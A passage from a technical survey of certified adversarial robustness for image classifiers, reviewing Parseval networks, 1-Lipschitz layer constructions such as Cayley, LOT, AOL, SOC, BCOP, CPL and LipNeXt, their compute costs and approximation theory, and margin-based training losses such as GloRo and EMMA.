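| CIFAR-100, adversarial | Ordinary | 79.23% | 67.06% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
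| | Parseval | 80.19% | 73.41% | 58.86% | 39.56% |
| SVHN, standard | Ordinary | 98.38% | 97.04% | 92.71% | 88.11% |
| | Parseval | 98.13% | 97.86% | 93.55% | 88.47% |

Without adversarial training, the Parseval networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones at every ratio in the table. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 40, where accuracy rose from 44.62% to 55.41%. The Parseval networks were also slightly more accurate on unaltered CIFAR images. On unaltered SVHN images, the table shows the ordinary network with the higher accuracy, 98.38% against 98.13%, although Cisse and colleagues wrote that the Parseval networks were more accurate on all the datasets.

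On CIFAR-100 at the largest perturbations (a ratio of 33), the adversarially trained Parseval network scored 39.56%, well below the 51.78% of an ordinary network trained the same way and slightly below the 41.19% of the Parseval network without adversarial training. The convex combinations seem to be responsible, since a version with orthonormal rows but ordinary residual sums scored 52.60% in the same test.

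The combinations can still help. With standard training, adding them to orthonormal rows raised the score at a ratio of 33 from 32.99% to 41.19% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.38% to 69.10% on CIFAR-10. Orthonormal rows alone did worse than the ordinary network on both datasets, so the full Parseval network's advantage there at this perturbation size depended entirely on the combinations. On SVHN, adding them lowered the score from 89.09% to 88.47%, while the ordinary network scored 88.11%.

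Cisse and colleagues also tested dense networks with four hidden layers of 2,048 neurons. Parseval training consistently beat weight decay on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it matched adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The match is impressive because the adversarially trained network had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of attack used in the test.

These scores are limited evidence of robustness because the attack was weak. It takes a single step and doesn't check whether a second would do more damage. Parseval training limits the ℓ2 norm, and the experiments measured changes by their ℓ2 length, but the sign method shifts every pixel by the same amount. To a first approximation, a change of a given ℓ2 length raises the loss most when it follows the gradient. A single step along the gradient could therefore have been a stronger attack at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

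### Later tests with stronger attacks

In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues retrained the 16-layer Parseval network on SVHN, with the β of 0.0001 that Cisse and colleagues had used there. They attacked it with 100 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner method, which uses repeated optimisation to search for a small damaging change. The Parseval network no longer had the advantage seen under the one-step attack. For changes of size 0.2, its accuracy was 71.35%, against 72.38% for an ordinary network with weight decay. The figures were 17.92% and 20.98% at size 0.5, and 0.94% and 2.02% at size 1.0.

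Tsuzuku and colleagues' method, which trains for a large margin relative to L, kept 55.11% accuracy at perturbation size 0.5. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 96.38%, about two points below the Parseval network's 98.30%. The same architecture could therefore be much more robust than Parseval training had made it.

Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018) reimplemented the method for CIFAR-10 in *Laplacian Networks*. They trained an 18-layer residual network with β = 0.01, more than thirty times the original value, and corrected all the rows at every step. They fixed both coefficients at 1/2 wherever two branches met. Across ten training runs, they confirmed that Parseval training improves accuracy on unaltered images. They divided their 3 by 3 convolution kernels by √7 (about 2.65), slightly less than the 3 that the unfolding bound requires.

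In the doctoral thesis *Graphs for deep learning representations*, Lassance (2020) reports the accuracy of Parseval networks under projected gradient descent. With 20 steps and a signal-to-noise ratio of about 33, the median accuracy was 1.72% for the Parseval networks and 1.18% for the ordinary ones. Cisse and colleagues had measured 69.10% and 67.21% at the same ratio with the one-step attack. The architectures and training differ, so the comparison is rough, but the drop from nearly 70% to below 2% is large enough to make the original figures weak evidence of robustness.

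The thesis also covers non-adversarial corruption, such as blur, noise and snow. These corruptions increased the error of Parseval networks slightly more than that of ordinary networks, relative to each network's error on clean images. On ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, Parseval training reduced accuracy on clean images from 52.1% to 48.1%. Lassance attributed this drop to difficulty in tuning β.

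### Batch normalisation and the missing certificate

Cisse and colleagues reported no certified accuracy, and their bound on the average loss doesn't certify individual images. They supported their claim that the weight matrices are nearly orthogonal with histograms from a dense CIFAR-10 network, where the singular values cluster tightly around 1. But a certificate depends on the largest singular value in every layer, and a histogram can look tight even if a few values are above 1.

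The penalty competes with the classification loss, so it does not guarantee a spectral norm of at most 1, although Luo and colleagues describe it as "ensuring" one. In their 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues more carefully explain that the few computationally practical steps bring the weights close to orthogonality but do not strictly constrain the Lipschitz constant.

Batch normalisation weakens the guarantee more than these small errors do. After training, it multiplies channel i by γᵢ/√(vᵢ + c), where γᵢ is a learned scale, vᵢ is the channel's variance estimated during training, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest of these factors in absolute value. If a channel's values have a standard deviation of 0.2 and γᵢ is 1, the layer stretches that channel by a factor of 5.

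Batch normalisation can also undo the rescaling of the convolutions. Dividing a convolution's output by 3 also divides its standard deviation by 3, so a batch normalisation layer directly after it multiplies by a factor three times as large. Apart from the effect of the tiny constant c, the two layers together compute what they would have computed without the rescaling. Tsuzuku and colleagues make the general objection that batch normalisation cancels the regularisation of the weights.

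The objection only matters if the Parseval networks contained batch normalisation layers. Cisse and colleagues derived constants for linear, convolutional and summing layers and for activation functions, but not for batch normalisation. They said their ordinary networks used it, but didn't make clear whether the Parseval networks did. Tsuzuku and colleagues state that the original experiments used it, so they kept it in their replication. Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019) also say, in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, that Parseval training disregards batch normalisation. If these accounts are right, even perfectly orthonormal weights would not guarantee a bound of 1 on the hidden layers.

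Lassance and colleagues add indirect evidence which suggests that Parseval training doesn't constrain the Lipschitz constant tightly. They argue that a tightly constrained network can't reach zero training loss, because it would have to give very different scores to similar images from different classes. Parseval training doesn't prevent the loss from reaching zero. They contrast Parseval training with L2NN, whose structure limits the Lipschitz constant directly. L2NN appeared the most robust to ℓ2 attacks of the four methods they considered, but its error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 20.9%, against 10.2% for the Parseval network. The two networks have different architectures, so the constraint may not explain all of this gap.

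A Parseval network can still be certified by measuring the norm of each convolution together with the batch normalisation that follows it, then using the product of these norms as L. Tsuzuku and colleagues did this for the SVHN networks. With their own training method, more than half of the test images had a certified ℓ2 radius above 0.029. They could not obtain certificates that strong for the Parseval network or the other baselines because, they argued, batch normalisation had cancelled the constraint on the weights and Parseval training does nothing to enlarge the margins relative to L.

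### What later work kept

Faster training is one of the better-supported benefits of Parseval networks. On both CIFAR datasets, they reached a given accuracy in fewer passes through the data than ordinary networks, and the correction added almost no computation to each step. Cisse and colleagues suggested that near-orthogonal weights keep the optimisation well conditioned, so that no direction in a layer learns far more slowly than the others, but they did not test this explanation separately.

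Near-orthogonal weights also spread the data's variance over more dimensions. In the third hidden layer of the dense CIFAR-10 network, capturing 99% of the variance took 81.9% of the dimensions, compared with 0.5% under weight decay. Cisse and colleagues read this as better use of the network's capacity. Tsuzuku and colleagues saw a possible drawback, because a layer whose singular values are all close to 1 can't easily discard features irrelevant to the task, and these may give an adversary more to exploit. The adversarially trained network used only 0.4% of the dimensions in that layer and resisted the one-step attack about as well, so this kind of robustness doesn't require high dimensionality.

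Later researchers kept the orthogonality constraint but replaced the penalty with layers whose weights satisfy the constraint after any gradient update. *Parseval Convolution Operators and Neural Networks* (2024) does this for convolutions. Some of these layers use the same update formula as Parseval training, but with β = 1/2 and several iterations each time the network computes its weights. This brings the singular values so close to 1 that the difference does not accumulate over 28 layers.

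## Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

The layers that replaced the Parseval penalty satisfy the constraint throughout training. Training adjusts free parameters θ, and a fixed formula Φ turns them into the matrix W = Φ(θ) that the layer applies. Φ(θ) has a spectral norm of at most 1 for every θ, so gradient descent can update θ without restriction. If the activations also have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product bound for the whole network is 1 at any depth, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

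Brau and colleagues point out that the main drawback of this approach is the extra computation during training. Φ is part of the network, so training has to evaluate it in every forward pass and differentiate through it in every backward pass. After training, W is fixed, so most constructions can compute it once and store it. The guarantee is exact in real arithmetic, but rounding and truncated iterations introduce small errors that a certifier must account for.

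### From free parameters to a weight matrix

Spectral normalisation is the simplest choice of Φ. It divides W by its spectral norm, usually estimated by power iteration, so the largest singular value becomes 1, but the others may be much smaller. For example, diag(10, 9) becomes diag(1, 0.9), and stacking thirty such layers shrinks the second coordinate to about 4% of its original size. Gradients shrink in the same way during backpropagation. For this reason, *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent et al., 2026), a Lipschitz-constrained object detector, uses near-orthogonal layers instead of plain spectral normalisation.

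An orthogonal matrix has no such weak directions. The Cayley transform produces one from a skew-symmetric matrix A, meaning a matrix whose transpose is −A. Any square θ supplies one as θ − θᵀ. The transform is

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Its transpose is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), which is also its inverse, so Q is orthogonal. Take the 2 × 2 matrix A with rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). The matrix I + A has rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1) and determinant 1.25, and its inverse is (I − A)/1.25. Therefore Q = (I − A)²/1.25. Squaring I − A gives the rows (0.75, −1) and (1, 0.75), and dividing by 1.25 gives

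Q = rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

Each row has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the rows are perpendicular. Q is a rotation by about 53 degrees. In general, if the entry is *a*, the angle is 2·arctan(*a*), so the transform can approach a rotation by 180 degrees but never reach it.

The matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, also turns a skew-symmetric matrix A into an orthogonal one, because the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. For the same A as before, it gives a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, in the opposite direction. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, notes that the exponential can produce only rotations, not reflections, and that its accuracy depends on the number of terms computed.

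Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) starts from an unrestricted matrix V and computes V(VᵀV)^(−1/2). This sets every singular value to 1 and keeps the singular directions, which is also the limit of the Björck iteration. LOT finds the inverse square root by a Newton method that updates two matrices together, starting from Y = VᵀV and Z = I:

Y ← ½·Y(3I − ZY), Z ← ½·(3I − ZY)Z.

Z converges to the inverse square root, not Y as *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) states. For example, with V = 0.5, Y tends to 0.5 and Z to 2, and the layer needs to multiply V by 2 to get 1.

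A faster way to orthogonalise V is the Gram–Schmidt process, which makes each row perpendicular to the earlier ones and rescales it to length 1. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) do this by using a Cholesky decomposition to find the lower triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = VVᵀ, then solving LW = V for W. They report that this is typically twice as fast as the Cayley transform.

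Block reflectors (BRO), the layers in Lai and colleagues' BRONet, need no iteration either. From a matrix V with fewer columns than rows, they compute

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This reverses every vector in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged, so it preserves lengths. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). A reflector is its own inverse, so one alone can't be the rotation from the Cayley example. Following this one with a sign change of the second coordinate gives that rotation.

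Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), from Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, only rescale the columns of a matrix P. They multiply column i by

dᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

To show that the result has norm at most 1, let T be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ. In each row of T − PᵀP, the diagonal entry equals the sum of the absolute values of the others. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues, so ‖Px‖² ≤ xᵀTx for every x. Substituting x = T^(−1/2)y gives ‖PT^(−1/2)y‖² ≤ ‖y‖², so the rescaled matrix PT^(−1/2) has norm at most 1.

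AOL makes perpendicular columns orthonormal, but it does not make every matrix orthogonal. If two columns of length 1 have an inner product of 0.5, the rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.58. Prach and Lampert found that training nevertheless brings the matrices close to orthogonality. *LipNeXt* and Hu and colleagues print the exponent in AOL's rescaling factor as −1 instead of −1/2. An implementation that used −1 would turn a single weight of 0.5 into 2, and the layer would double distances.

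### Convolutions

A Fourier transform splits a wrapped convolution into one matrix per frequency. The convolution is orthogonal if all of these matrices are. Cayley, LOT and BRO convolutions therefore apply their dense-layer formulas at each frequency, using the complex-conjugate transpose instead of the ordinary transpose.

The resulting kernel generally fills the whole image, even if the free parameters describe a 3 by 3 kernel. The inverse in the Cayley transform shows why. For a small A, it expands into

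(I + A)⁻¹ = I − A + A² − A³ + …

If A is a 3 by 3 convolution, A² combines pixels up to two steps apart and A³ up to three. The series has infinitely many terms, so the resulting kernel can be as large as the image. With 64 channels and a 32 by 32 image, such a kernel has about 4.2 million weights, compared with 36,864 for a 3 by 3 kernel. Implementations avoid building this kernel by multiplying in the Fourier domain and transforming the result back. They still have to orthogonalise about half of the 1,024 frequency matrices at every training step; the other half follow by symmetry.

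Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) avoids the Fourier transform by using the exponential series. It builds a skew-symmetric kernel L, rescales it to limit its norm, and computes

x + L⋆x + L⋆L⋆x/2 + …,

where ⋆ is convolution. Singla and Feizi, who introduced SOC in 2021, used five terms during training and twelve afterwards. Each term requires another convolution of the actual input, so in the original implementation there is no finished kernel to store. Boissin and colleagues instead combine the terms into one kernel after every weight update. That saves memory, because training no longer has to keep an intermediate image for every term, but it brings only a limited gain in speed: five successive 3 by 3 convolutions have the reach of an 11 by 11 kernel, and standard software is optimised for small ones.

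Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP) constructs an ordinary small kernel that is orthogonal. Its basic step splits each pixel's channel vector into two perpendicular parts, leaves one in place and moves the other to the neighbouring pixel. Each pixel then holds the sum of two perpendicular vectors, whose squared lengths add, so the total squared length over the image stays the same. BCOP composes horizontal and vertical versions of this step with one orthogonal matrix across the channels.

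BCOP builds a 3 by 3 kernel from five matrices, which it orthonormalises with the Björck iteration. For c channels, one matrix is c × c and the other four are c × c/2, so together they contain 3c² parameters, compared with 9c² for an unconstrained 3 by 3 kernel.

BCOP doesn't natively support strided convolutions, where the kernel moves several pixels at a time. Adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) combines BCOP with a kernel whose width equals its stride. The windows of such a kernel don't overlap, so orthonormal rows are enough to give a Lipschitz constant of 1. AOC merges the two kernels into one and also supports dilation (gaps between the pixels a kernel reads) and groups of channels. AOL also extends to convolutions, where convolving the kernel with itself gives the sums in its scaling formula.

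### Layers with a built-in activation

An ordinary residual block can double distances, and Parseval networks prevented this by averaging the two branches. The convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier and colleagues keeps the input at full strength and subtracts a specially shaped branch:

x ↦ x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is usually ReLU. At any input where no neuron is exactly at zero, each ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1. With these slopes in a diagonal matrix S, the layer's derivative is I − (2/‖W‖²)·WᵀSW. The eigenvalues of WᵀSW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the derivative lie between −1 and 1. The derivative is symmetric, which means its spectral norm is at most 1. Adding the branch instead of subtracting it would allow a constant of 3.

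CPL estimates ‖W‖ by power iteration, which can return too small a value. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) replaces the single factor 1/‖W‖² with one factor per neuron, 1/Tᵢ, where

Tᵢ = Σⱼ |WWᵀ|ᵢⱼ·qⱼ/qᵢ

and the positive numbers qᵢ are learned. This is the AOL argument with adjustable weights, and it gives a valid bound without estimating a norm.

Sandwich layers, by Wang and Manchester, put a ReLU between two different matrices:

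x ↦ √2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b).

Ψ is a learned diagonal matrix with positive entries. A version of the Cayley transform produces A and B so that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. For a single neuron, A and B are numbers whose squares sum to 1, and the steepest slope of the layer is 2AB, which is 0.96 when A = 0.6 and B = 0.8. The constraint applies to the pair, so √2·B alone may stretch distances by up to √2 as long as A offsets this.

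That freedom didn't help in the 2024 comparison by Prach and colleagues. According to the *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”*, the gradient norm in a small Sandwich network fell from 0.18 at the output to 0.0000003 at the first convolution. They left the Sandwich layer out of the main results because the network's early layers were so difficult to train.

### Optimising on the orthogonal matrices

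*LipNeXt* (January 2026) drops Φ and trains the orthogonal matrix directly. Let X be the current matrix and G the gradient of the loss. An ordinary step, X − ηG, would generally break orthogonality, so the optimiser first removes the part of G that causes this. XᵀG is the sum of a symmetric part, which would stretch X, and a skew-symmetric part, S = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX), which only rotates it. The optimiser keeps XS, the projection of G onto the tangent space, which is the set of directions in which X can start to move while remaining orthogonal.

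At X = I, for example, a gradient with rows (1, 2) and (0, 3) splits into a symmetric part with rows (1, 1) and (1, 3), which is discarded, and a skew part with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is kept.

Even a straight step in a tangent direction leaves the orthogonal matrices slightly, as a straight line leaves a circle. The update therefore follows the curve:

X ← X·exp(−ηS).

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new X is also orthogonal. LipNeXt uses a variant of Adam, which destroys the skew symmetry by rescaling each entry of the gradient separately. An implementation has to restore it before taking the exponential. The paper's pseudocode omits this step, although its update formula for plain gradient descent includes it.

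A full matrix exponential at every step would take a lot of computation, but with small learning rates the exponent is close to zero and a few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of the exponent A is below 0.05, adds a third-order and then a fourth-order term for larger exponents, and computes the full exponential only when the norm reaches 1. With the shortest series, one step can multiply the largest singular value by at most about 1 + 2 × 10⁻⁷.

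These errors build up over thousands of steps, so LipNeXt computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ once per epoch (a pass through the training data) and resets X to UVᵀ, the closest orthogonal matrix.

LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, which periodically averages the current weights with those from several steps earlier. Averages of orthogonal matrices are usually not orthogonal. For example, the average of the identity and the 53-degree rotation shrinks every vector to 89% of its length. LipNeXt instead returns to the earlier matrix and applies half of the accumulated rotation. Without either the reset or Lookahead, ordinary and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about a point or less in most cases.

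This kind of optimiser works on matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent that acts directly on a convolution kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz, and LipNeXt avoids the problem by having no convolutions. Each block instead computes

Z = σ(M·Rᵀ·Shift(R(X + p)) + b),

where M and R are orthogonal matrices across the channels and p is a learned value for each image position. The shift moves one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the remaining three quarters in place. Since R chooses which combinations of channels move, the operation resembles BCOP's basic step, but without building a kernel.

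A theorem about single-channel convolutions motivates the shifts. If the convolution wraps around at the edges and preserves the length of every image, its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps change its sign.

In one dimension, a convolution preserves all lengths only if its kernel is perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. When a kernel of width k is shifted by k − 1 pixels, only the two end entries overlap, so one of them must be zero. Dropping that zero and repeating the argument on the shorter kernel eventually leaves a single entry.

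The theorem's proof needs an image at least 2k − 1 pixels wide, a condition missing from its statement. In a narrower image, the copies of the kernel also overlap around the edge. For example, on a row of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves the length of every input even though it is not a shift. Small kernels on ordinary images satisfy the condition, so the conclusion about shifts still holds for them.

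The shifts are LipNeXt's only way of combining information across positions before the final pooling. Removing them lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel lowered it from 85.0% to 79.0%, perhaps because no channel then kept information about its original position. The final pooling takes the ℓ2 norm of each channel over the image, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

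### Activations that preserve gradients

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it works poorly with norm-constrained matrices. For example, the earlier network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, but dividing each of its two weight matrices by √2 to satisfy the constraint reduces the output to |x|/2.

No other choice of weights in a plain chain of layers can fix this. The function |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 except at zero. Since no layer can stretch the signal, every layer must preserve its full length to produce that slope. A ReLU that is off blocks its part of the signal, so every neuron that carries some of the signal must stay on. If this holds at every input, no relevant neuron ever switches, and the network computes a straight line instead of |x|.

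*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* solves the problem with GroupSort, an activation that divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. Near any input without ties, sorting only permutes the neurons, so it preserves the length of every gradient. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MinMax or MaxMin. A network can use it to compute |x| with two weight matrices of norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, MinMax sorts this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and an output layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|.

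Householder activations generalise MinMax. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) describes them as leaving a vector unchanged if it lies on one side of a plane and reflecting it if it lies on the other. MinMax's swap of two values is one such reflection. Boissin and colleagues found that a published implementation omitted a factor of 1/√2, which made its Lipschitz constant √2 instead of 1. Ten such activations would raise the network's true bound to 32.

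LipNeXt's activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. With β = 1/2 it is equivalent to MinMax up to a rotation. Rotating a pair (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back gives the larger and the smaller of a and b. The surrounding orthogonal matrices can absorb the rotations. Changing β changes how nonlinear the layer is. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the default of 0.75 was slightly more accurate than MinMax on unaltered images, at 85.0% against 84.4%.

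### What these networks can represent

A 1-Lipschitz network can't represent functions steeper than its bound, and it may also be unable to approximate some functions that respect the bound. This matters in practice because, according to *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), fitting the training data generally seems harder for these networks than generalising from it.

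The standard proof uses a restricted form of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which guarantees that a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired if the family meets two conditions. The first is that it contains the maximum and the minimum of any two of its members. The second is that, for any two inputs and any two values no further apart than the inputs, some member takes the first value at the first input and the second value at the second.

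Sorting computes maxima and minima, and *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* used this to prove that norm-constrained GroupSort networks are universal approximators. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses the ℓ∞ norm and does not immediately carry over to ℓ2, the norm used in most Lipschitz certificates. The theorem also does not bound the depth a network may need. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) noted that nobody had yet proved such a result for any fixed depth.

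Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved universality in ℓ2 for ReLU networks with residual layers of the CPL type,

x ↦ x − τWᵀσ(Wx + b), with ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2.

For a single number with W = −1, τ = 2 and b = 0, the layer computes x + 2·ReLU(−x), which is |x|. With W = (−1, 1)/√2 and the same τ and b, it turns a pair (x₁, x₂) into its maximum and minimum, so one residual ReLU layer can reproduce MinMax exactly. The argument about plain ReLU chains doesn't apply because the skip connection carries the signal when a neuron is off, and the layer reflects the signal when the neuron is on.

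Murari and colleagues' first theorem lets both width and depth grow. It requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but doesn't limit the norm of the matrix at the input, which makes the construction awkward to train. Their second theorem adds norm-constrained linear maps between the residual layers. A fixed width is then enough, and simple norm limits on each layer guarantee the 1-Lipschitz bound.

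A classifier outputs a vector of scores. Brau and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the general vector case is unknown, whereas Murari and colleagues state that their first result extends to vector-valued functions. Neither theorem establishes how large a network a given task needs or whether training will find the right weights.

### Memory, speed and inference

In 2024, Prach and colleagues compared seven constructions using the same architecture, loss and graphics card (an A100). The table shows how many epochs each completed in two hours on CIFAR images, for networks of about 25 million parameters (fewer for BCOP). The complexity formulas cover the computation on the weights in each step for an s × s image, c channels, a k × k kernel and t inner iterations.

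| Layer | Work on the weights | Epochs in 2 hours | Work per input after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | s²c²k² | 522 | Two convolutions |
| AOL | c³k⁴ | 367 | One convolution |
| SLL | c³k⁴ | 353 | Two convolutions |
| SOC | c²k²t | 201 | Repeated convolutions |
| BCOP | c³kt + c³k³ | 94 | One convolution |
| Cayley | s²c³ | 70 | Fourier transforms |
| LOT | 4s²c³t | 11 | Fourier transforms |

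The Fourier methods are slow because the computation they do on the weights grows with the image area. They also need much more memory during training. The largest LOT network, with about 100 million parameters, did not fit into 80 GB. After training, Cayley and LOT still store weights for every frequency, while the other methods use about as much memory as an ordinary convolution.

Speed did not determine certified accuracy. SOC, CPL and LOT achieved good certified accuracy on the smaller images. Prach and colleagues suggest that skip connections help, since CPL, SLL and SOC all have them, and that AOL and LOT benefit from starting close to the identity. They found no evidence that layers which may shrink distances suffer from vanishing gradients. *LipNeXt* reproduces a newer comparison of seven methods on a stronger common backbone. Their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255 were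 within two percentage points of each other, so computational requirements and compatibility may now matter more than the choice of formula.

Newer implementations have also changed how much computing time these layers need. Boissin and colleagues report that AOC takes at most 1.13 times as long as plain convolution on ImageNet, a benchmark of large photographs, with batches of 256 images. LipNeXt's optimiser adds at most five matrix multiplications per update, and the network trains stably in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. On a machine with eight H100 graphics cards, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch. BRONet took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters, partly because its Fourier transforms need complex-number arithmetic, so it cannot fully use low-precision hardware.

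### Matching the construction to the constraint

If training compute is limited, CPL is a good starting point. Prach and colleagues recommended it overall for its accuracy and low resource use, and it also did best on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 256 by 256 pixels. SLL is the closest alternative that avoids estimating a norm. SOC reached slightly higher certified accuracy on CIFAR, but its repeated convolutions make it a poor choice when predictions have to be fast.

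AOL and BCOP are better for fast predictions because they produce an ordinary convolution kernel. AOC has the same advantage and suits architectures with strides, dilation or grouped channels. Cayley, LOT and BRO are easiest to justify for dense layers, which don't need the Fourier transform, or for small images, where the transform is fast. The Cholesky method is faster than Cayley for square dense layers.

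LipNeXt is the best documented option for very large models, since it has been trained with up to two billion parameters. However, its optimiser requires square matrices and its blocks replace convolutions, so it can't simply be inserted into an existing convolutional network.

Existing architectures often require a mixture of layer types. Lébé and colleagues started from SSD, a standard convolutional object detector. They used reshaped kernels with orthonormal rows for most convolutions and AOC for the one dilated layer, and replaced ReLU with GroupSort. They kept one max-pooling layer with overlapping windows, which multiplies the Lipschitz bound by 3, and left the part that predicts box coordinates unconstrained. They also had to train without the usual pretrained weights, which do not satisfy the orthogonality constraints.

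## Training a 1-Lipschitz network for large margins

The certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz network is its margin divided by √2, but none of the layer constructions makes the margin large. Multiplying every score by 0.001 in the last layer would keep the network 1-Lipschitz and leave its predictions unchanged, but it would make every certified radius a thousand times smaller. Brau and colleagues warn that training without regard to the margin can produce certificates that are correct but close to zero. The main way to avoid this is to train with a different loss.

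### Ordinary cross-entropy

Cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the true class. With two classes and a margin M, this is log(1 + e^(−M)). An unconstrained network can reduce the loss just by scaling up its scores, which does not increase the certified radius. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a larger margin always means a larger certified radius.

Whether training keeps enlarging the margin depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the loss multiplies the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by 100 before applying softmax. An image with a margin of 0.05 then has a scaled margin of 5, so its loss is only 0.007 and the gradient is close to zero. Enlarging the margin further would barely reduce the loss, although the image's certified radius is just 0.035. Without the factor of 100, the loss at the same margin is 0.67, and its gradient still raises the margin.

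However, the margins of all images can't grow together. Two certified balls around images with different predictions can't overlap, because a point in both would have two predictions. If the images are a distance d apart, their certified radii therefore add up to at most d. Brau and colleagues describe the losses below as policies for allocating this fixed margin budget. Ordinary cross-entropy has no target margin. With two classes, the size of its gradient is 0.5 at M = 0 and still 0.35 at M = 0.6, about the margin needed for a radius of 108/255. It therefore keeps enlarging margins that are already sufficient, possibly at the expense of other images.

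### Losses with a target margin

Certifying a radius of ε requires a margin of √2·ε. The hinge loss uses this target directly:

max(0, √2·ε − M).

The loss is zero once the margin reaches the target. Below the target, its gradient has the same size everywhere, so an image that needs only 0.01 more margin counts as much as a badly misclassified one.

A smoother version subtracts an offset m from the true class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature t, and applies cross-entropy:

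t · CrossEntropy(softmax((s − m·e)/t)).

Here s is the score vector, and e has a 1 in the position of the true class and zeros elsewhere. Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced the offset, typically √2·ε, and Prach and Lampert added the temperature t. As t approaches zero, the loss approaches a hinge loss with target m. A higher t keeps the gradient substantial well beyond the target. Brau and colleagues report that increasing t raises certified accuracy at large radii but reduces clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images).

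Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives the true class a score of 1.0 and two other classes 0.6 and 0.1, and the target radius is 108/255. The required margin is 0.599 and the actual margin is 0.4, so the hinge loss is 0.199. With an offset of 0.599 and t = 1, the true class's score becomes 0.401, which is below the runner-up's 0.6. Its softmax probability is

1/(1 + e^0.199 + e^(−0.301)) = 0.338,

and the loss is −log 0.338, or 1.09. Ordinary cross-entropy gives 0.73. With t = 0.1, the loss is 0.212, already close to the hinge loss.

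### GloRo and EMMA

GloRo, short for "globally robust", turns certification into a classification problem. Leino and colleagues introduced it in 2021. If j is the predicted class, GloRo adds an artificial class ⊥ with the score

s⊥ = maxᵢ≠ⱼ (sᵢ + ε·Kⱼᵢ),

where Kⱼᵢ is the Lipschitz bound for the difference between scores j and i, in the sharper version that uses the last layer's weight vectors. If ⊥ has the highest score, the network cannot certify its prediction at radius ε. Training applies cross-entropy to all the classes including ⊥.

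GloRo does not require orthogonal weights. Training estimates the norm of every layer, and gradient descent keeps these norms small because they enter the loss through Kⱼᵢ. In a 1-Lipschitz network, Kⱼᵢ is at most √2, so the example has s⊥ = 0.6 + 0.599 = 1.199. This exceeds the true class's score of 1.0, so the image is not certified at 108/255.

Because s⊥ takes a maximum, the artificial class acts only on the nearest rival. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, found that this rival often changes when there are many classes. During the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, more than 30% of the images had a different nearest rival from one epoch to the next, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Lowering one rival's score can let another take its place, so one epoch may undo the progress of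 the previous one.

Their alternative, Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), handles all the rivals at once. For true class y and rival i, it first computes the radius that the network currently certifies against that rival:

κᵢ = (s_y − sᵢ)/K_yᵢ.

It then limits κᵢ to the range from 0 to ε to get ε̃ᵢ, and adds ε̃ᵢ·K_yᵢ to the rival class's score. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the resulting scores.

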